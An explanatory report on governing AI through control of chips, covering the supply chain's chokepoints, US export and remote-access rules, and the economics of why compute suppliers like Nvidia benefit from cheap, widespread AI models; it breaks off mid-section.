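# Compute suppliers' commercial incentives and the limits of chip-based AI governance

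## Why are AI chips a point of control, and who holds it?

Chip-based AI governance is the attempt to influence who can develop or run artificial intelligence, and how, by controlling the specialised chips it depends on. These chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Very few companies can make the chips, or the machines and memory needed to produce them. A larger but still modest group installs the chips in data centres and rents them out. Since 2022 the United States government has decided which countries and customers may have advanced chips, and has required these companies, the compute suppliers, to turn the others away, even though they earn more when more customers buy more compute.

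### The case for governing compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is the input a government can most easily control. They acknowledge that Tim Hwang had pointed to the importance of chips in 2018, but their paper develops the argument in full. The argument rests on four properties of compute.

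Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, in a building with heavy cooling and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues mention a Microsoft site in Iowa of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. It probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if only by unplugging it. Data and algorithms lack this property. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

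Chips are also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count them, and each model has a known speed, so governments can write numerical rules. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with only one or a few companies at several of its stages. These stages are chokepoints because whoever controls the companies there controls the product.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and don't rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Concentration, unlike the other three properties, describes a market, which can change.

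The paper also argues that control should start with training rather than use. A trained model is a file that thieves can steal, and each copy can run on relatively few machines, so a government that waits until the model is in use may never find all the copies. A large training run is much harder to hide. The paper concedes that a small specialised model can be dangerous without much compute, that better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires, and that controls give buyers a reason to evade them.

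But the power to exclude people from using a chip belongs to whoever has the chip. A government that wants to withhold compute from someone has to work through the company that makes, sells or hosts it.

### One chip's route through the supply chain

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has other companies make them. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the AI computing power that five large designers delivered in the last quarter of 2025. Google's share works out at about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's at 5% each, and that of China's Huawei at 3%.

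These shares are measured in H100-equivalents. To calculate them, analysts divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiply by the number of chips. The research group Epoch AI uses the same unit in its own database. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from the specifications, and that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

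Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) above 90%. That figure left out custom chips such as Google's TPU, so a lower share in a count that includes them wouldn't by itself show a decline. But the TPU, which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom, is becoming a serious rival. Josh You estimates that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 (*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Google long kept TPUs for its own data centres, but in October 2026 OpenAI said that it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

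Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. In practice, that foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next largest were Samsung, with 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the more advanced manufacturing processes at about 90% in 2020.

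TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A chip factory also needs many other tools. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, names Tokyo Electron in Japan and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States among the main toolmakers.

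An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data. Three companies dominate the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (shares are rounded). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics, not company accounts, to estimate that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion.

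Companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then build the finished chips into servers. Nvidia sells many of its chips to assemblers and distributors rather than to the final user. This matters for enforcement because the chip designer may be two or three sales away from the company that uses the server.

Most servers go to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other important buyers are AI developers and the neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) splits Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and AI labs. So Nvidia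 depends on the smaller buyers more than their share of the world's AI compute would suggest. Tunguz also notes that the hyperscalers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

About 72% of the AI compute that suppliers have delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The AI chip supply chain has the fewest companies at its start, but those companies know the least about how the chips are used. ASML knows which factory receives each of its machines, but not who will train models on the chips made there. Cloud companies know, or can find out, who is renting their servers, but there are many cloud companies. A government that wants information about users therefore has to deal with the many firms at the end of the chain rather than the few at its start.

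### Four instruments and the firms that must act

**Export controls** are legal rules that bar companies from sending a product to certain countries, buyers or uses, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls on chips. Each exporter, from Nvidia or AMD to the server makers and resellers down the line, must find out who the customer is and either refuse the sale or apply for a licence. BIS also reaches foreign firms such as TSMC, through a rule that extends US controls to goods they make with American technology, software or equipment.

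The persistent problem is diversion, in which a controlled chip goes to a buyer, place or use that its export terms forbid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a "knowledge" standard limits exporters' liability for the end use of what they sell. This gives sellers some reason not to look closely into how their chips will be used.

**Customer checks** fall to the companies that rent out chips. A developer in Shanghai can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing anything, and a rule that covers only shipments does not stop this remote access. The cloud company has to find out who the customer is, and often who owns the customer.

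A US rule of November 2026 requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small part of a modern data centre. The rule adds together sites that operate as one. It also applies if the operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive, so one check at the time of sale isn't enough.

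**Reporting thresholds** require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission at 10²⁵.

Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate a training run's total operations by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieves and the time it takes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 30,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. The developer has to do the reporting, but its cloud provider has most of the same numbers, so Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring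 reports from both.

**Hardware-enabled mechanisms** are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that report, prove or limit where or how someone uses the chip. They depend on chip designers, because only companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google can build them in before manufacture. Two 2025 bills in Congress (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705) would have the Commerce Department set standards for these mechanisms.

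Foundries also play a part. Under US rules, TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approved or authorised status is a controlled data-centre chip, unless someone shows otherwise. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through a front. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei has used other design firms to get its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC.

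### US chip rules, October 2022 to December 2026

The United States has relied on export controls far more than on the other instruments. The controls began on 7 October 2022 with a policy that, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The policy also restricted chipmaking tools and the components of those tools.

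| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below them |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
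| August 2025 | BIS approves sales to China of two reduced chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales to China of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a licence too |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds licensing for five countries and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

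The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could get chips without a licence. Most other countries needed licences and faced a cap on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before it had much effect.

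However, it stayed on the books for another 18 months, and according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, including parts that restated older guidance. One doubt was whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries needed licences. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, but that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

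The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November. Besides remote access, it covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS did not write the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

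### Suppliers as enforcers

Almost all of this relies on suppliers to do things that cost them money, whether turning away a buyer, questioning a tenant, or building in a feature that customers may not want. Suppliers have grown quickly by doing the opposite. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Can rules work if they depend on firms that profit from the spread of the controlled product?

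AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so a supplier that refuses one customer can usually sell the same chip to another. The supplier may lose almost nothing at first, but it loses more later if the customer it refused learns to do without its chips. The profit motive alone therefore doesn't determine whether a supplier will refuse a customer.

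## Why would a chip supplier gain from cheap, widespread models?

AI chips and AI models are complements, products that buyers use together. A company that offers a chatbot needs both a model and the compute to run it. If models get cheaper, more companies can afford to offer chatbots, and demand for chips rises. A chip supplier can therefore profit from cheap models without selling any itself.

Chip suppliers have a reason to want many AI developers and low prices for AI, which may conflict with a government's wish to limit who can develop it. The argument predates computers, and people often overstate it. It combines three motives, some of which weaken more than others when chips are scarce.

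### Copper, zinc and brass

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined one company owning all the copper in a market and another owning all the zinc. He assumed that both metals cost nothing to produce and were useful only for making brass.

Brass makers care about the total price of copper and zinc. If the zinc company raises its price, people buy less brass, so the copper company loses sales too, but the zinc company has no reason to care about that loss. The copper company ignores the zinc company's losses in the same way, so both charge more than is good for either of them. Cournot proved that brass always costs more under two separate monopolists than under one company that owned both metals. If the demand for brass is 100 minus its price, for example, the separate companies charge 33.3 each, for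 a total of 66.7, and earn 2,222 between them. A merged company would charge 50 and earn 2,500.

Economists now call this double marginalization, because two sellers each add a profit margin to the same final product. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) illustrates it with sandwiches. One company has a monopoly on peanut butter, and a second company has a monopoly on jelly. Each jar costs $2 to make and sells for $4, and each company sells 2 million jars a year, for a profit of $4 million. If the jelly company cut its price to $3.20, each company would sell 2.6 million jars. The jelly company's profit would fall to $3.12 million, so it has no reason to cut its price, but the peanut butter company would earn $5.2 million without changing its own price.

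Chips and AI models are complements, so when models get cheaper, demand for chips rises. The economist Hal Varian argued in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001) that a company cutting its own price may gain or lose, depending on how many more customers it attracts, but it always gains when the seller of a complement cuts theirs.

### Commoditizing the complement

Varian lists five ways a company can lower the price of a product that complements its own. It can buy the complement's seller and set both prices, agree to share revenue with the seller, promise to cut its own price if the seller does the same, or help the seller reduce its costs. It can also encourage competition in the seller's market, so that rivals force the price down. This last strategy is called commoditizing the complement, because a product becomes a commodity when many companies offer interchangeable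 versions of it, and its price then falls towards its cost.

Varian's *Innovation, Components, and Complements* (2003) adds practical methods, such as pushing for common standards, buying minority stakes in companies, and entering the market oneself to get it started. Nvidia has invested in AI developers and released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so people understandably apply the theory to it.

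Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002) popularized the idea among programmers. Spolsky, a software developer who had worked at Microsoft, wanted to explain why large companies were paying to develop software they gave away. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting company, and it could sell more of its consultants' time if the software they installed was free.

*Laws of Tech*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes the strategy as a substitute for owning the whole supply chain. A company dominates one layer of a product and encourages so much competition in the other layers that no second monopolist can appear. Gwern compares the ideal version to an arms dealer who sells to all sides. Having one customer is bad for the dealer, and having two is also bad because they can still cooperate, but having three is much better.

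The standard historical case is Microsoft and the personal computer. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published the technical details, so that other companies could make add-ons such as memory cards. Microsoft supplied the operating system but was careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence. When other manufacturers cloned the IBM PC, Microsoft sold them the same software. Competition among the manufacturers drove down the price of PCs, people bought more of them, and each one needed an operating system.

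According to court findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), Microsoft sold MS-DOS and Windows mostly by licensing them to PC makers, who usually installed the software and sold it with the computer at a single price. Any saving on the hardware therefore made the whole package cheaper.

Microsoft didn't pass on similar savings. According to excerpts from the findings on the technology site CIOL, a November 1997 Microsoft study concluded that the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and Microsoft chose $89. IBM tried and failed to regain control of the PC with a patented design for its internal connections, which other manufacturers couldn't copy without a licence.

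Intel, which made the processors, followed a similar strategy. *Information Rules* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) describes how Intel helped create competition in video cards, sound cards, hard drives and PC assembly. Microsoft and Intel depended on each other, but each stood to gain if the other's product had several suppliers and its own had no strong rival.

In the PC industry, Microsoft sold software and commoditized hardware, and most of what Intel commoditized was other hardware. But an AI chip supplier would have to commoditize software, which Spolsky thought was far more difficult. A hard drive from one computer works in another, but people don't readily give up a program they know, even for a free one. A supplier that publishes a free model won't lower the price of the best models much unless customers see the free one as a real substitute.

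### A worked example

To see how much a chip maker could gain from competition among developers, suppose that a single chip maker sells compute to AI developers, who use it to provide AI services. Each unit of service takes one unit of compute. If developers offer Q units of service in total, each unit sells for P = 100 − Q. Chips cost nothing to make, and developers pay only for compute.

The chip maker first sets a price, w, for each unit of compute. Then n equal developers decide how much to offer, each taking the others' amounts as given. A developer that offers q units earns q(100 − Q − w). It keeps expanding until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when

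100 − Q − w − q = 0.

Because the developers are all alike, q is Q/n. Putting this into the equation and rearranging it gives

Q = n(100 − w)/(n + 1).

The chip maker's profit is wQ, or w(100 − w) × n/(n + 1), where n is the number of developers. Whatever n is, profit is largest when w = 50, and the chip maker earns 2,500n/(n + 1).

| Developers | Price of AI services | Compute sold | Chip maker's profit | Developers' combined profit |
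|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 556 |
| 5 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 2,083 | 347 |
| Very many | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |

The chip maker's profit doubles when the number of developers goes from one to very many. It charges the same price for compute however many developers there are, so the whole gain comes from selling more compute.

Most of that gain comes from the first few rivals. Adding a second developer provides a third of it, and having five in total provides two-thirds. A chip maker therefore has a strong reason to prevent a monopoly in AI models, but much less reason to add more developers once several are competing.

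With very many developers, the chip maker earns 2,500, the same as if it were also the only developer, and it doesn't have to buy any of them.

The first row shows a worse case of double marginalization than Cournot's. Brass cost 66.7 when the two metal companies set their prices at the same time, but AI services cost 75 here because the chip maker sets its price first. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) shows that setting prices in sequence leads to higher prices whenever demand is a straight line, as it is here, though it can lead to lower prices with some curved demands.

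The example also assumes a single chip maker. If two equal chip makers competed on quantity, each would gain only about 556 from the move to very many developers, compared with 1,250 for a monopolist. A supplier that spent money to create competition among developers would also increase its rival's sales.

### Three motives

In the worked example, the supplier wants many developers so that it can sell more chips, but a supplier might also want them for two other reasons.

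In the example, developers have no bargaining power and accept the price the chip maker names, but a very large customer would negotiate. A single developer and the chip maker could agree on 50 units of compute for a fixed sum and divide a joint profit of 2,500, as much as a merged company could earn. In a more general setting, Spulber (2016) found in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* that when the sellers of complementary inputs bargain with the producers who use them, they reach the output that maximizes their joint profit, which eliminates Cournot's problem.

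If the companies can bargain this well, a second developer doesn't increase total sales, but it greatly changes how the companies divide the money. With one developer, the chip maker and the developer might each take half, or 1,250. With two, the chip maker can offer all 50 units to the higher bidder, and each developer would be willing to pay almost 2,500 rather than get nothing. The chip maker could still lose out if the two developers agreed to keep their bids low. Gwern's arms dealer, who worries that two customers might cooperate, fits the motive of getting a larger share better than the motive of selling more.

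The other reason is lock-in. Shapiro and Varian explain that customers become locked in when they invest in durable things that work with only one system, which can include their staff's skills. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running code on its chips. A developer that has spent years tuning its code for CUDA has to redo some of that work to switch to another company's chips.

A chip supplier can encourage the spread of cheap models by giving away models and tools that work best on its own hardware. Varian illustrates the same approach with cheap printers that need expensive ink. According to press figures he cites from 2001, Hewlett-Packard's printer supplies made about $500 million in operating profit on sales of $2.4 billion, while the rest of the company lost $100 million on sales of $9.2 billion.

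Some free products don't lock customers in. Sun Microsystems sold computers, but it also promoted Java, which let developers write programs that run on any manufacturer's machine. Spolsky thought this was a blunder because it made Sun's computers easier to replace. A free AI model that ran equally well on every chip would have the same drawback for a chip supplier. It might still increase sales, but it wouldn't keep customers on the supplier's software.

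### What changes when chips are scarce

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a common objection to the theory is that suppliers gain nothing from extra customers when they have already sold every chip they can make.

Competition among developers can raise a chip maker's profit even when it can't sell more chips. Suppose the chip maker in the worked example can produce no more than 25 units. With one developer, it already sells all of them at a price of 50. When more developers compete for those chips, it can raise the price to 62.5 with two developers and to almost 75 with very many. Its profit rises from 1,250 to almost 1,875.

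However, users still pay 75 for AI services in every case, because the amount of compute hasn't changed. The chip maker has taken the 625 that the single developer was earning. While it is sold out, it can therefore gain from competition among developers without AI becoming any cheaper or more widespread. If it keeps its prices below what buyers would pay, perhaps to preserve their goodwill, new customers only make the wait for chips longer.

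A shortage weakens the incentive only temporarily. Suppliers are expanding quickly, and one that expects to have far more chips to sell in two years has a reason to look for customers now. But during a shortage, the wish to sell more chips explains a supplier's actions less well than it would in normal times.

### Profitable developers buy chips

In the worked example, developers' profits don't affect the chip maker. In practice, leading developers buy or rent enormous numbers of chips to train a model before selling any access to it. Much of the money comes from investors who expect profits later. If competition wipes out those profits, the orders for training chips may disappear too.

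Suppose each developer in the example must also spend 100 on chips for training. With four developers, each earns 100 from selling services, just enough to cover this. With five, each would earn only 69, so the market can't support a fifth. The chip maker gets 2,000 from compute for services and 400 from compute for training, or 2,400 in total.

Suppose that someone publishes a free model that is just as good. Anyone with compute can offer the service, developers' profits disappear, and nobody pays for further training. The chip maker earns 2,500, only 100 more than before. It could easily lose that gain, because models stop improving without training, and users may not be willing to pay as much as they would have for better ones. If the most that anyone would pay for a unit of service were 97 instead of 100, the chip maker's profit would be 2,352, less than the 2,400 it earned with four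 profitable developers.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a chip supplier shouldn't want its customers' profits to fall to zero. It might do best with several rich developers at the frontier and cheap models some way behind them. The cheap models would spread the use of AI without ruining the supplier's largest customers.

According to Gwern, Stability AI paid for the development of many image-generation models, including Stable Diffusion, and released them for anyone to use for free, but few people wanted its paid services. The benefits went to competitors, hobbyists and companies that rented out cheap GPUs, while Stability used up its investors' money. Sellers of compute therefore gained, but they couldn't rely on Stability to keep paying for new models.

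### Buyers that can make their own chips

The largest buyers can also design chips themselves. Gwern argues that companies such as Apple and Amazon can't risk depending on a would-be monopolist like Intel, but describes their efforts to replace the most advanced general-purpose processors as largely negotiating tactics. That description no longer fits AI chips, given the rapid growth of Google's TPU.

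If developers in the worked example could get equally good compute elsewhere for 30 a unit, the chip maker couldn't charge more than 30. With very many developers, its profit would fall from 2,500 to 2,100. It would still gain from competition among its customers, but it would lose far more if a large customer left.

Designing an advanced chip is so expensive that it only makes sense for a company that needs a huge amount of compute. Small customers can't credibly threaten to design their own chips, so a supplier has a reason to prefer them even when they don't pay more.

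A company that makes both chips and models has another advantage because it adds one margin instead of two. In the worked example, such a company would charge users 50 if it had the market to itself, while a single developer buying from a separate chip maker would charge them 75. A chip supplier whose customers compete with Google, which makes both, therefore has one more reason to want those customers to keep their prices low.

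### What each motive predicts

The three motives often lead to the same behaviour. A supplier might release a free model to increase demand for chips, to weaken a powerful customer or to draw programmers to its software. Other choices reveal more about the supplier's motives, especially during a shortage.

| Motive | Expected behaviour | Behaviour while sold out | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
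| Selling more chips | Supports anything that increases the total use of compute, but loses interest once several developers compete | Raises prices or expands production, and spends little on finding customers for immediate sales | The supplier turns down higher offers in order to serve particular customers |
| Limiting buyers' power | Invests in challengers and favours small buyers, especially over companies that design their own chips | Reserves scarce chips for smaller buyers, even at a lower price | The largest buyers get the best terms and the first deliveries |
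| Keeping developers on its software | Gives away models and tools tuned for its own chips, and sells cheaply where a rival's software is spreading | Continues to do both, and sets aside chips for new developers | The supplier pays for software that runs equally well on rivals' chips |

None of this evidence would be conclusive. A large buyer may get good terms because it orders early and pays in advance, and a supplier that cares about buyers' power may still have to accept those terms. It would be more informative if a supplier sold scarce chips to a small cloud company when a hyperscaler had offered more, because the supplier couldn't then be trying to earn as much as possible from the current sale. Gwern mentions rumours that Nvidia has favoured customers such as Oracle and CoreWeave over Amazon and Google, but gives no figures for their offers.

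CoreWeave's early funding of EleutherAI, which tried to produce an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3, is easier to interpret. CoreWeave rents out chips made by other companies and has no chip software of its own, so software lock-in is an unlikely motive. It could expect to gain if more people had a large model and needed somewhere to run it.

A supplier's main motive also affects how much it loses by obeying an export control. During a shortage, a supplier that mainly wants to sell more chips can easily replace a customer it refuses. A supplier that mainly wants to keep developers on its software loses more even then, because the developers it turns away will write their code for another company's chips.

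## Do the firms at the chokepoints behave as the theory predicts?

Nvidia does nearly everything the theory predicts. It sells most of the world's AI chips, gives away models that run on them, owns stakes in leading developers and guarantees the debts of companies that buy its chips. But it may have other reasons for all of this, and companies elsewhere in the supply chain behave quite differently.

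### Nvidia's free models

Nvidia publishes a family of open-weight language models called Nemotron, along with much of the data behind them. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nemotron 3 Super has about 128 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was Nvidia's most capable open model at its release. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang (2026), reports that by September 2026 the company had released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and was the site's largest contributor. Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*).

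The Decoder also reports that Nvidia will spend $26 billion over five years on open models, citing a financial filing and WIRED interviews with Nvidia executives. The figure probably comes from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026Results*, published in November 2025, which lists $26.0 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier, to support Nvidia's research and development and its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. The entry doesn't mention open models. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* gives the same interpretation of the figure and spreads the payments over six fiscal years, with a peak of $6 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. So the $26 billion is a budget for rented compute, an unknown share of which goes to open models.

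Even if all $6 billion of its spending on models went to open ones, Nvidia could easily afford it. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. At that margin, it could cover the $6 billion with about $8 billion of extra chip sales, less than 2% of what it now sells in a year. The giveaway is therefore weak evidence for any particular motive, because even a very small benefit would justify it.

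Huang has linked open models to chip sales. When Nvidia published its results in August 2026, he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that demand now came from many labs and startups and "a thriving open-model ecosystem". This spread of demand is close to what the theory predicts a chip seller would want, though an executive talking to investors has a strong incentive to describe demand as broad.

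Another explanation is that Nvidia trains models to learn what its future chips will need. According to Nvidia's *Open Secret*, work on Nemotron led to NVFP4, a format that uses four bits for each parameter during training and now influences the design of future systems. This is a good reason to train models but a weaker reason to publish them, since Nvidia could learn most of this in private. Publishing also brings in improvements from outside, and Nvidia acknowledges using Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, both Chinese open models, in its work on Nemotron's training data.

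Nvidia's spending on its own models is hard to explain by the simplest version of the theory, in which it only wants models to be cheap, because it could leave Alibaba and DeepSeek to pay for them. The Decoder suggests that Nvidia is responding to the dominance of Chinese open models and trying to keep developers on its own hardware. This makes sense if Nvidia expects Chinese developers to tune their models for Huawei's chips, or expects some Western companies to refuse Chinese models.

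Hugging Face will be a useful test of the lock-in explanation. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, about a fifth of one quarter's profit. Huang promised that the site would not require Nvidia chips and would keep supporting other companies' hardware. If Nvidia keeps this promise, it will be paying for a service that also helps its rivals, which a supplier interested only in lock-in wouldn't do. But companies often make such promises when they announce an acquisition, and Nvidia could keep this one while making its own chips the easiest choice on the site.

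### Stakes and guarantees

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). In October, Parekh put Nvidia's whole portfolio at nearly $100 billion, including stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Huang explained the strategy to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, in *Jensen Huang*. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang replied, "We don't pick winners," and said that when he invests in one model company he invests in all of them. He said that when Nvidia started, 60 companies were making 3D graphics chips, and Nvidia's design was so wrong that nobody would have expected the company to survive.

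A chip maker that wants several developers to compete would invest this way, but so would any investor who couldn't tell which lab was going to win.

Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early, and in return Anthropic used their compute. Huang had assumed that AI labs could raise money from venture capitalists, and didn't realize how much they would need from their suppliers. He called this his mistake and said he wouldn't make it again. By his account, investment influences which chips a developer uses. He also claimed that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and called it "a unique instance, not a trend". OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs too makes that claim harder to maintain.

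Nvidia's largest guarantee also looks like a defence against rival chips. In August 2026 it announced $105 billion of support for loans behind PORTS-Pike, a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Ohio. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The guarantee begins only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way. The exclusivity condition doesn't increase the total use of AI, because other chips could do the same work. The deal also fits poorly with a wish to limit buyers' power, since it strengthens one very large buyer, though Nvidia may prefer a strong OpenAI to an even stronger Google.

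Nvidia helps neoclouds buy its chips. The chips are expensive, and lenders usually won't finance the full cost. Parekh, drawing on The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, explains that Nvidia's investments help fill the gap. Nvidia also agrees to pay landlords if a tenant defaults, and promises to buy computing capacity. These promises reduce the risk for lenders, who then finance data centres full of Nvidia chips. In CoreWeave's case, Patel cites reports of a $2 billion investment and a backstop of up to $6.3 billion.

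| Type of support or commitment | Latest amount |
|---|---|
| Stock bought in other companies, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion |
| Credit guarantees, including $105 billion for PORTS-Pike | $118 billion |
| Future commitments to neoclouds | $32 billion |
| Commitments to Nvidia's own suppliers | $390 billion |

The last three rows add up to $540 billion, which matches the total for suppliers and customers that Shilov (2026) gives in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The Information had counted as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments for data centres at the end of the July quarter, plus more than $7 billion invested directly in AI cloud companies. That is more than the $150 billion in the second and third rows, but the two counts may cover different things, so the difference isn't evidence that Nvidia is pulling back.

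### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia gives money to companies that spend it on Nvidia's chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could say Nvidia was generating its own demand.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make. If nobody else would have bought them, Nvidia has acquired a $10 billion stake for $2.5 billion before tax. But chips are scarce, and Nvidia could have sold these to someone else for cash, so the stake costs it the full $10 billion. During a shortage, investing in a customer mostly affects who gets the chips, not how many Nvidia sells.

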